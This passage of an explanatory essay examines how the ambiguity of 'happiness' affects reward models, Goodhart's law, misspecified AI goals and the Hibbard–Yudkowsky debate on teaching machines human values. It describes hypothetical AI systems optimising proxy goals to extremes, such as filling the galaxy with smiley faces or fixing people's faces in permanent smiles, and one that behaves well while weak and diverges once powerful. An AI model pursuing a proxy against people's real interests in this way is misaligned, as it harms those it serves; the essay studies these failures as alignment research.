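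For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single normal curve, as we would expect if everyone were estimating the same answer with some error. The other was a mixture that could add more curves if one seemed inadequate. They then checked which model better predicted the ten remaining ratings. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a second curve that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

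Testing on fresh ratings guards well against groups that appear by chance. But a single group with lopsided ratings could still be mistaken for two, and overlapping groups are easy to miss with so few ratings, so the 20% figure is rough. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also analysed each pair of sentences separately, so they could identify groups of ratings but not whether the same people kept giving the unusual answer.

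They also tested whether more context would make people agree more. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Longer texts are harder to read carefully, which could explain some of this increase. But evidence for separate groups also increased between words and sentences, and reading errors alone shouldn't produce that. A longer biography of Ruth might likewise fail to reduce disagreement about whether she is happy, and could give each side more evidence for its own answer.

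### Reward models trained on mixed labels

Developers of AI systems often collect comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels. People choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns from these choices to give each response a score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores imply an even split, and a one-point lead for A implies that 73% prefer A. The method does not distinguish an even split in which everyone is indifferent from one in which two groups firmly disagree.

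*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as who made the comparison or which meaning of a word they had in mind. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, which is essentially how often people prefer an option to a randomly chosen alternative.

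If half the labellers choose the happier of two people by evaluation, half choose by affect, and they split ties evenly, someone high on both measures wins 83% of comparisons with the other three kinds of people. Ruth and Dan each win 50%, and someone low on both wins 17%. The reward model therefore gives Ruth and Dan the same middle score, although every labeller would put one of them at the top and the other at the bottom.

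A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their opinions. Suppose the labellers who care about evaluation always rank Dan below people who are low on both measures, although they consider him equally unhappy. Dan's share of wins falls to 42% and Ruth's stays at 50%, so the model now ranks her above him.

Comparisons don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose leaving out the grant information is worth 1 point each to 80% of students, and including it is worth 2 points each to the other 20%. Leaving it out is then better, with an average benefit of 0.8 points per student compared with 0.4. If including it is worth 10 points each to the minority, including it is better, with an average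 of 2 points compared with 0.8. The comparisons are split 80 to 20 in both cases, so a method that relies only on them must get one case wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

As an improvement, they propose giving each response a range of possible scores. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves, attributing the rest to hidden context. With one version of their method, the share from the responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method could therefore detect that the labels mixed two aims without being told which aim lay behind each label.

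The range of scores can also be used to rank responses more cautiously. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Ranking responses by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13% in one version, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A similarly cautious model of happiness would give a high score only to people who count as happy in both senses. That might be a sensible policy, but it is a third rule, different from the two the labellers used.

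This kind of disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgements about AI responses, in which several people had compared or rated the same pair. Their preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disagreements the researchers analysed, while differences over how long a response should be contributed to 38% and 44%. The request itself was ambiguous in about a fifth of cases. For instance, when someone asked an AI system to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server and the other began acting as one.

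Standard reward models did not reflect these disagreements well. On a five-point scale, one model trained on combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when people agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when people strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a model that predicts a range of scores, which was better at telling pairs that divided people from pairs they agreed on.

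Preserving every disagreement between labellers isn't always best, however. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compared groups of models trained to preserve disagreement with groups trained to suppress it, and found that which worked better depended on how the disagreement was structured. This makes sense, because models that preserve disagreement caused by random mistakes are learning noise.

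### What further questions can settle

How much a program can recover depends partly on whether the data show who gave each label. Anonymous labels for Ruth and Dan give only two percentages, which are too few to work out what share of labellers uses each of the four rules. That would mean solving for three unknowns, since the four shares add up to 100%. If half use "high evaluation" and half use "high affect", both percentages are 50. They are also 50 if half use "both" and half use "either", or if everyone decides mixed cases by tossing a coin. No amount of anonymous data can distinguish these possibilities.

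We can tell these cases apart by asking each labeller about both Ruth and Dan. In the first case, everybody calls exactly one of them happy. In the second, half the labellers call both happy and half call neither happy. With coin tosses, each of the four possible pairs of answers appears a quarter of the time. That would also happen if a quarter of labellers held each rule, so we would have to repeat the questions to distinguish coin tosses from this mix of rules.

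Labellers can also give their reasons. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing between classifiers by checking which part of an ordinary training image each one relies on, without labelling any new images. Similarly, a labeller could explain that she called someone happy because he thinks well of his life. Her explanation would help to distinguish the rules even if all her examples were high on both measures. But she may never have thought about people who are high on only one, and then her explanation won't show whether she would count them as happy.

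Even if we knew exactly how many people use each rule, we wouldn't know which one a particular speaker has in mind, so we might still have to ask.

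## What happens when one sense of happiness is pursued to extremes

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happiness" from many cases. Her father points out a millionaire who has a loving family and spends his days hiking, surfing and playing with his children, and says the man must be very happy. Her mother points out a prisoner in chronic pain and says he must be very sad. Like the examples used to train the program, these cases don't show the child whether the word refers to affect or to life evaluation.

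Suppose someone then asks her to compare a Finn who thinks highly of his life but feels little positive emotion with a Costa Rican who has the opposite combination. (Costa Rica now ranks high for life evaluation too, so the example is dated, but any such pair would do.) Alexander expects her to have an opinion, which probably depends on chance details of how she first learned the word. Another child with the same lessons might have the opposite opinion. Both would still say that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans, and they could go years without realising that they mean slightly different things by the word.

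Alexander doesn't conclude that happiness is unreal. He compares it with strength, which combines arm strength, grip strength and much else. These correlate closely enough that we can call Mike Tyson stronger than an 80-year-old woman without testing each muscle. But another very strong man might have better arms than Tyson and a weaker grip, and then it is unclear who is stronger.

### Two measures that follow bell curves

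Alexander took the statistics from Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Lewis observes that the tallest people aren't the best basketball players, and the fastest servers aren't the best tennis players, although height and a fast serve both help. If we plot two correlated measures against each other, the points roughly fill an ellipse. The end of an ellipse is rounded, so the rightmost point is not the highest.

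We can work out how large the gap should be. Let X be a person's affect and Y their life evaluation, each in standard deviations from the average, and suppose the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. We can then write

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z follows a standard bell curve and is unrelated to X. This gives Y a variance of r² + (1 − r²) = 1 and a correlation of r with X, as required. Z averages 0 whatever X is, so people who are 4 standard deviations above average in affect will be 4r above average in life evaluation, on average. If r is 0.5, that is 2. (The values of r here are illustrations, not estimates.) Only about 32 people in a million are at least that cheerful, but about 23,000 in a million have a life evaluation above 2. Lewis gives the same example but mistakenly calls 0.5 the R-squared, which is r². An R-squared of 0.5 would make r about 0.71 and the expected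 life evaluation 2.8.

Suppose two judges each decide which of two randomly chosen people is happier, one by affect and the other by life evaluation. The two people's gaps in affect and life evaluation also have a correlation of r. Apart from scale, we can write the gap in affect as W and the gap in life evaluation as rW + √(1 − r²) V, where W and V are independent and follow the same bell curve.

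If we plot W against V, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Each judge's answer depends on which side of a straight line through the centre the point falls, and the angle between the two judges' lines is arccos(r). They disagree when the point falls in either of the two wedges between the lines. These take up 2 arccos(r) of the circle's 2π radians, so the probability of disagreement is arccos(r)/π. The probability that they agree is therefore

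1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This is about 67% if r is 0.5 and 86% if r is 0.9. Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock (2001) prove in *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions* that the same relation holds for other continuous distributions with elliptical contours, including some in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

The formula casts doubt on Alexander's suggestion that two people might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover their difference. If two judges compared random pairs of people, each using a different single measure, that much agreement would require a correlation above 0.99999 between the measures. At 0.59, the measured correlation between usual happiness and the ladder, they would agree only about 70% of the time. But people may mostly discuss clear cases. When two people are 6 standard deviations apart in affect, the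 judges agree 99% of the time even if r is 0.5. Most of us probably also give both measures some weight. If one judge counts affect twice as heavily as life evaluation and the other does the reverse, they agree about 88% of random pairs when r is 0.5.

One of Alexander's readers suggested choosing the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. For two positively correlated measures on a standard scale, the weights are always equal, and the sum captures (1 + r)/2 of the variation, where r is the correlation. The weights are equal because the measures are on the same scale, regardless of how much each one matters. As another reader replied, someone who thinks only feelings matter has no reason to accept equal weights.

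Affect and life evaluation are less closely correlated at the extremes. Among people more than 3 standard deviations above average in affect, a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population drops to about 0.15, and one of 0.9 drops to about 0.48. Within this group, cheerfulness therefore predicts less well who rates their life most highly. But as a group they still rate their lives highly, about 1.6 standard deviations above average if the overall correlation is 0.5.

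*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the benign case, the measure's correlation with the goal falls towards zero as we select for higher scores, but the goal's value keeps rising. Picking the most cheerful people is an inefficient way to find people with high life evaluations, but it doesn't backfire.

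Pursuing a measure of happiness to extremes can backfire with other distributions. Suppose a questionnaire score is a person's true happiness plus an error, and the error is occasionally enormous. Very high scores will mostly be due to errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the frequency of extreme errors determines whether pursuing a measure too far is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. In one version, the true value averages 1 overall, but only about 1/400 among cases that score above 20.

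### Moral theories and the railway map

Alexander is mainly interested in morality. He thinks our moral theories all fit the same everyday judgements, for example that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Their recommendations differ once somebody has the power to take one of them to its extreme. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might fill the universe with drugged rats. A follower of a religious morality might have everybody sing hymns for ever.

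Alexander doubts that the ellipse fits these cases. The man with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a universe of drugged rats is an abomination from a religious point of view, not even second best. He therefore compares moral theories to the railway lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines run together from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

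His doubt seems justified. One reader defended the statistical picture by suggesting that moral theories are like measures with a correlation close to 0 instead of close to 1. But if two measures are unrelated, the best outcome on one should be about average on the other. It would be terrible only if the two measures conflicted at the extreme, and we can't predict that conflict from everyday cases where they agree.

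Alexander finds the same conflict within himself, because he has moral intuitions in favor of following all the lines at once. Wherever he ends up after they separate, he will feel he has gone badly wrong. Someone who has always used "happy" to mean pleasant feelings combined with a good opinion of one's life might similarly be repelled both by a life of constant pleasure that she would despise and by an admirable life without any enjoyment.

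He thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on our own conception of it. He thinks those who believe in independent moral facts can simply do what is right. This seems too quick, because they still have to find out what is right. If their evidence consists of judgements about everyday cases, it may fit several theories equally well.

### Creating things that did not exist before

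The bell-curve calculations apply to choosing among people who already exist. A powerful intervention can instead remove the link between two measures. Suppose affect and life evaluation are correlated because health and friendship improve both. A drug that acts only on mood could raise someone's affect by 4 standard deviations without improving their health or friendships. Their opinion of their life might stay the same, or fall if they began to neglect their friends. We can't use the correlation among people who haven't taken the drug to predict which will happen, even if it is 0.9.

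Stuart Armstrong takes this much further in *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*. Penguins belong to the bird cluster partly because nothing else is much like them. Armstrong imagines using genetic engineering to create "panguens", a large family of waddling, swimming, cold-climate animals, mostly mammals, that can all breed with one another and with penguins. Penguins would then belong to a tight cluster of panguens, and grouping them with birds would seem pedantic.

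He uses the same method to reclassify Abraham Lincoln as a bird. He imagines hybrids that fill the gap between humans and birds, and others that form a smooth series between lizards and every mammal except humans. Lincoln would then belong more naturally with the bird-humans than with the mammal-lizards, though nothing about Lincoln would have changed.

Armstrong gives the example of a superintelligent system told to make humans happy. Its designers define humans as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails, and happy humans as those that smile and have high levels of certain hormones. Both definitions work fairly well for things that exist today, but the system could satisfy them by building tiny robots with painted smiles and some hormones around their processors. A definition that sorts existing things well can fail badly on things that don't exist yet, and a more powerful system can create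 more of them.

An engineer might create billions of minds that feel intense pleasure but can't form any opinion of their lives. The two senses of happiness, feeling good and judging one's life to be good, would then no longer go together across all minds, even though ordinary people hadn't changed. Anyone who had learned the word "happy" from human examples would have to decide whether it applied to these minds, and those examples would not help.

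A commenter replied that some categories depend on history. Penguins are birds because they descend from birds, and engineering can't change their ancestors. This protects "bird" quite well. It helps less with "happy human", because we want the system to bring about more happy humans, so we can't exclude everything it causes. Requiring them to descend from humans in some way isn't enough, since the system could copy the shape of its smiling objects from human faces. Armstrong would start from the actual set of happy humans and have the system extend it as we would, proceeding cautiously when the usual features no longer go together.

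### An incomplete list of what people value

Even without new kinds of minds, pursuing one valued thing can use up the resources that others need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent whose goal includes only some of the things a person values. In the paper's model, the person is better off whenever any valued feature increases and nothing else changes. Resources are limited, every increase in a feature uses some of them, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

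If such an agent reaches a final state, every omitted feature must be at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could reduce one a little further and use the freed resources to raise something on its list. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the agent will eventually push the person's utility down to any level we care to name, or below it, if two further conditions hold:

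- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

A system that recommends online content illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the community's well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in its goal. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two features they include.

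A smaller version shows why. Suppose utility is affect plus life evaluation, neither can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Someone starts with an affect of 2 and a life evaluation of 9, a total of 11, and an agent raises only her affect. Spare resources let her affect reach 4.4 without lowering her life evaluation, which brings the total to 13.4. After that, raising her affect further lowers her life evaluation. The total peaks at 14.1, when both are about 7.1, and then falls to 10, when her affect is 10 and her life evaluation is 0. The loss is limited here because life evaluation can't fall below 0, but the theorem concerns cases in which an omitted feature can fall much further.

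The result depends on trade-offs that get worse as they continue. The first condition therefore excludes the case where each extra point of affect always lowers life evaluation by exactly one point, so that the total never changes. Worsening trade-offs seem plausible for happiness, because a little more pleasure in a very pleasant life probably matters less than the last of someone's self-respect. It is less clear that affect and life evaluation compete for resources. If pleasant days are part of what makes people think well of their lives, an agent may be unable to raise affect while driving life evaluation to its lowest level.

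Another objection is that a goal can be wrong without leaving anything out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth raised this in a review published the same year. Neth suggested also studying goals that respond to every valued feature, but in a simplified way.

One of their own models covers errors of any kind. The world has a limited number of possible states, which people value from 0 to 1, and the agent may value some of them wrongly. If people consider no state perfect, one error can be enough for disaster. For example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It values three settings correctly but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash. If people do consider some states perfect, disaster also requires the agent to undervalue every one of those. With 100 states, 10 of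 them perfect, that takes at least 11 errors. People who would be fully content with many different outcomes are therefore safer. The result shows that a disastrous goal could be almost entirely correct, but not that training is likely to produce one.

### When the senses stay together

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition under which pursuing the wrong measure does little harm. Suppose affect and life evaluation, on a common scale, never differ by more than half a point in any life that could be brought about. Let v be the highest possible life evaluation. The life with that evaluation has an affect of at least v − 0.5. The life with the highest affect has at least as much affect, so its evaluation is at least v − 1. Pursuing affect alone therefore leaves life evaluation at most 1 point below its maximum. But this is guaranteed only if the limit holds for every possible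 life, including ones nobody has led, so checking it only in ordinary lives is not enough.

A high correlation isn't a substitute. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from an AI system:

| Answer | How often the system normally gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
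| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the system's normal answers, score and quality correlate at about 0.88. Yet the answer with the highest score is the worst of the three. The correlation is high because the bad answer is too rare to affect it much. Experiments have produced similar failures. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that agents trained on flawed goals often did worse on the true goal, although the flawed and true goals were positively correlated in three of the four environments tested.

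Affect and life evaluation are most likely to keep rising together when we act on something that improves both. Having someone to count on predicts both measures, so helping lonely people find friends is a safer way to raise affect than a drug that acts on mood alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an agent whose goal omits some features does no harm if it holds those features constant and values the others correctly. If it can't do that, people can keep checking and regularly update its goal to cover whatever would currently benefit them most for the resources used. In the example with a total of 11, they would have the agent raise affect first and stop when it equaled life evaluation. This works only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and if people know what the goal leaves out.

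Mild optimisation, deliberately stopping short of the highest score, requires less knowledge of what is missing. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the example with three answers, picking from the top half gives an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the system's normal answers and 0.4 for always taking the highest score. The bad answer makes up only 4% of that top half.

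How well this works depends on the fraction we pick from. Picking from the top 10% gives an average quality of 0.80, but picking from the top 3% gives 0.57, which is worse than not optimising. The change comes at about 6%, which we can calculate only because we know the true quality of every answer. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this point in advance for real systems, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle.

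A quantilizer's safety also depends on the options it picks from. If a planner ranks the ways of life that people already lead by affect and chooses from the top tenth, she is unlikely to choose permanent sedation or a world of engineered minds. But she will sometimes choose a life like Dan's, because it is not especially rare for people to enjoy most days while thinking their lives are failures. She will also miss any better way of life that nobody has tried.

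## Writing human values into instructions for AI systems

Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed making intelligent machines safe by teaching them to value human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines had learned as the basic values of far more intelligent machines, with people's happiness acting as a reward and their unhappiness as a punishment.

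Yudkowsky criticised the idea in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, asking whether a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. He added in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that such a machine would recognise human expressions better than people do.

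In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether they belong in the same category. A computer can tell two photographs apart if a single pixel differs, but to decide whether both show a smile, it needs a rule about which differences matter. Suppose its training examples are smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. These labels fit a rule that counts a molecular smiley face as a smile, but they also fit a rule that doesn't. A machine could therefore detect exactly how the smiley face differs from a human face and still classify both as smiles.

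He also tells a story about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. He couldn't trace the story, and it may be untrue. Researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified 100 further photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The 100 further photographs had the same fault, so testing on them didn't reveal the problem.

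Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile because Hibbard knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. The right boundary for "smile" therefore depends on the purpose, and new situations can involve considerations that were absent from the training examples. Labeled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not help a machine decide whether doctors should have ended life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no influence on the labels.

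Hibbard had already revised his proposal by the time of the emails. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, using agreement from the people it already recognised to correct what it learned. In a reply also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) said he saw no relevant difference. He argued that while the machine was weak, it could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have occasion to correct it about them. Once it was powerful, the smiley faces would vastly outnumber the people frowning at them. He also rejected the idea that a clever machine would realise what its programmers had meant and correct itself, because its code determines how it behaves and isn't a set of instructions for it to check.

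A machine rewarded for producing smiles would have the wrong goal even if it recognised smiles perfectly. Yudkowsky expected it to behave well at first, while pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles, and later to fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Rewarding smiles would also lead the machine to rank Dan's life above Ruth's, although nobody had decided that affect matters more.

Hibbard later changed the target. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledges a mistake in the original proposal and quotes his 2008 version, in which machines must value people's "long-term life satisfaction". This target favours Ruth over Dan. He may well have had good reasons for the change, but studying more smiling faces could not have provided them.

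### What language models know

Some readers think language models have settled this dispute in Hibbard's favour. When one of them asked a language model about filling the world with molecular smiley faces, it gave the answer most people would. Yudkowsky had also mocked the hope of teaching a network to play chess by showing it winning and losing games, yet networks that learn from chess games and positions now play well. These readers think it doesn't matter that a vast number of rules fit any set of examples, because networks tend to learn the sensible ones.

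Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he doubted whether an intelligent machine would care what people mean by "smile", not whether it could work that out. They argue that a model trained to produce answers people rate highly will condemn molecular smiley faces because that answer is rated highly, which doesn't show what the model would do with more power. The critics point out that *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a word like "good". By that standard, a model that learns from human writing and classifies new cases correctly counts against the essay.

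The critics seem right about communicating human values to an AI system, and the defenders seem right about motivating the system to act on them. A system trained on a great deal of human text has far more evidence of what people mean than one trained on a few labelled faces, and Yudkowsky underestimated how much this would help. But a system can describe ordinary usage accurately without using it to choose what to do, just as a skilled forger can know what counts as a genuine banknote and still make fakes.

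A language model that understands "happy" as English speakers do also can't choose between the word's senses from that understanding alone. It will know that Ruth and Dan are each happy in one sense and not in another. But if someone tells it to make people happier, it can't work out from its knowledge of English which of the two to help first.

It is also unclear how closely language models' concepts match people's. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared models with classic experiments on categories, including typicality ratings for 552 items, and found that the models broadly reproduced people's categories but missed finer distinctions. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* examined narrower categories, such as kinds of bear, using 187 concrete Italian words. Models and people agreed poorly when they gave examples of a category, worked out a category from its examples or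 judged how typical an example was.

Differences like these can matter even when everyone shares the same values. A young child who thinks a tall glass always holds more than a wide one may agree with an adult that everybody should get the same amount of juice, then complain when the adult pours equal amounts into glasses of different shapes. An AI system and its users could likewise agree about which qualities are good but disagree about which things have them.

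Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, looked for such differences with deliberately odd questions. A model's answer to whether a car is a vehicle may only repeat its training text, which is much less likely to discuss whether an olive is a vehicle. The researchers asked both models and people whether objects from the categories in Rosch and Mervis's experiments belonged to their own category and to the others. The models differed from people on a range of concepts. They classified "words" as vehicles and as clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and things from other categories as weapons. Rane and colleagues also show that such mistakes can lead to worrying behaviour in later tasks.

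Some of these answers may reflect a different sense of the word rather than ignorance. A cucumber is a fruit to a botanist, and people do call words a vehicle for ideas. In those cases, the model would have learned both senses but used the one that people answering the same question had set aside. This explanation won't cover every mistake, but for happiness it would be more worrying than ignorance, because a model that uses every sense fluently could use the wrong one without anyone noticing.

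### Five ways to follow one instruction

Suppose a violinist has a tremor in her hands. A drug would stop the tremor and let her return to the career she is proud of, but would leave her in low spirits on most days. On scales from 0 to 10, it would raise her life evaluation from 5 to 7 and lower her affect from 6 to 5. Her clinic has told an AI system to recommend whatever will make its patients happier.

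The clinic could choose one sense of happiness. If it chooses life evaluation, the system recommends the drug, and if it chooses affect, the system advises against it. An explicit definition is easy to check, and people who dislike it know what to object to. Yampolskiy (2013), who writes about machines that take their goals too literally, suggests that an unambiguous language for communicating with them might help. The clinic could record its definition clearly in such a language, but it would still have to choose one. Patients who care about something the definition omits would be served worse, especially if the system pursues the definition to extremes.

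The clinic could instead give each sense a weight. If life evaluation has a weight of w and affect has a weight of 1 − w, the drug changes the violinist's score by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

The system therefore recommends the drug if w is more than a third. With equal weights, her score rises by half a point.

But the answer depends on the units. If the clinic recorded affect from 0 to 100, the same drop in mood would be 10 points, and the system would recommend the drug only if w were above five sixths. Converting both changes to standard deviations would remove this dependence. If the standard deviation on the original scales is 2 for life evaluations and 1 for affect, the drug raises the first by one standard deviation and lowers the second by one, so the threshold becomes a half. But a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and greater variation among other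 patients doesn't make a change matter less to the violinist.

The weights could also represent the chance that the clinic meant each sense. If there is a 60% chance that it meant life evaluation and a 40% chance that it meant affect, the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the system recommends the drug. This is a reasonable way to act on a guess about what the clinic meant, but it still assumes that a point of life evaluation is worth the same as a point of affect, and it doesn't help if the clinic had never considered patients like the violinist.

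A more cautious system would keep both senses and act only when they agree, so it would make no recommendation about the drug. This protects patients from a serious mistake in either sense, but the violinist would keep her tremor and her life evaluation would stay at 5. Because a loss in either sense rules out a drug, the system would also reject one that greatly improved a patient's opinion of her life but caused a barely noticeable dip in mood.

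We can estimate how often such a system would be stuck. Suppose the effects of treatments on the two measures follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.59, the figure for usual happiness and the ladder. (Effects of treatments could be more or less closely related than differences between people.) By the formula for two judges, the senses would agree about 70% of treatments. If the clinic added a third sense, such as meaning, with the same correlation to each of the others, all three would agree on only

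1/4 + 3 arcsin(0.59)/(2π),

or about 55% of treatments. The more senses the clinic tries to respect, the less often the system can do anything.

When the senses diverge, the system could ask the clinic which one it meant, or ask the violinist whether she wants the drug. The second question seems more useful, because her answer may reflect things that neither scale measures. But she has to predict how months of low spirits would feel, and her answer may depend on whether the system first mentions her career or her mood. If the drug's effects are reversible, she could try it for a month and then decide. Asking also takes people's time. With the same assumptions, a system that considered 1,000 treatments would have to ask about roughly 300 of them, and some of the patients would be too ill to answer.

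Finally, the clinic could let context decide what the word means, as Alexandrova's contextualism about well-being might suggest. A system in a depression clinic would take "happier" to mean better affect and advise against the drug. One in a clinic that helps musicians return to work would take it to mean a better opinion of one's life and recommend the drug. Each reading may be sensible where it is used, but the violinist could attend both clinics in one week and get opposite advice from systems given the same instruction. The clinics may not realise that their systems have settled on a meaning, so nobody is likely to review it.

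Asking seems best for a single patient who can answer, since almost every view of happiness gives her own informed choice some importance. Asking works less well for a health service deciding whether to fund the drug for thousands of people, because some would want it and some wouldn't, and the money could go to other treatments. The service could fund the drug and let each patient choose, but to compare it with a treatment for low mood, it would need to weigh life evaluation against affect. It would be better to publish those weights than to leave them implicit in the word "happiness".

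### Why clustering cannot make the choice

Better data on how people use the word "happy" wouldn't settle which sense to use. Suppose researchers surveyed every English speaker and found that 90% used it for affect. The clinic might still have good reason to recommend the drug. It presumably cares about happiness because it wants its patients' lives to go well, and a majority's use of a word doesn't show which life would be better for the violinist.

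Finding clusters among people wouldn't show which kind of happiness is better. If patients fell neatly into two groups, one with pleasant days and the other with lives they were proud of, we could more easily predict what a treatment would do. But to recommend moving a patient from the first group to the second, we would also need to make a value judgement that the second was better for her. Clustering can't justify that judgement, because it starts from distances between points, and those are the same in both directions.

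Philosophers disagree about what would make such a judgement correct. Moral realists believe that some claims about value are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist could say that the drug is better or worse for the violinist even if she and everyone she knows believe the opposite. On this view, surveys are at best indirect evidence, just as patients' opinions are indirect evidence about whether a drug causes liver damage. A realist should also worry about permanently fixing a definition in a powerful system, because everyone who approved it might be wrong.

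Subjectivists believe that value depends on people's attitudes. On the simplest version, the drug is better for the violinist if she prefers the life it would give her, so information about her preferences is direct evidence of what is better for her. However, she may prefer the drug today, regret it in a year and be glad of it when she is old. A subjectivist has to say which of these attitudes count, and whether to go by her actual attitudes or the ones she would have if she were better informed. Statistics can describe all her attitudes without showing which ones count.

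Yudkowsky seems to want his argument to work on either view. He writes that the correct classification depends on the programmer's preferences, or on what he calls an idealised process that we name "right". In either case, the training data don't contain the answer.

Some realists might resist this. If Bishop is right that well-being is a self-sustaining network, researchers could learn about the violinist's well-being from data. They could discover, for example, that the drug strengthens her network because her career brings her friends and confidence. But they would need Bishop's theory to know that they had measured well-being, and a hedonist could accept all their data and still advise against the drug.

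### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, who imagined the panguens and helped develop ACE, has a proposal for systems that meet cases their training didn't cover. He uses the term "reward splintering" for when a goal that is well defined in one picture of the world stops being well defined in another. The violinist's drug would splinter the goal "make people happy" if a system had learned that goal only from clear cases. Armstrong calls the ability to deal with this "concept extrapolation", which means safely extending a concept beyond the narrow range of cases in which a system learned it.

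By 2026 he was applying the idea to values under the name "value generalisation". He compares three approaches:

- **Naive generalisation.** The system applies the rule it has learned to whatever it meets next. A program that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them will call a husky in snow a wolf.
- **Guided generalisation.** People watch the system and correct it whenever it goes wrong, so most of the judgement about new cases is theirs.
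- **Explicit generalisation.** The system can itself extend concepts in a way that people would accept, and human supervision helps but isn't essential.

Armstrong wants the third. He thinks values need special treatment because a system can test its beliefs about the world against observations. If the concept "human" stops being useful for prediction, the system can drop it, and its predictions may even improve. But if people's values refer to humans, something has to keep filling that role in the system's goals, and the system can't learn from observation that it has extended the concept wrongly.

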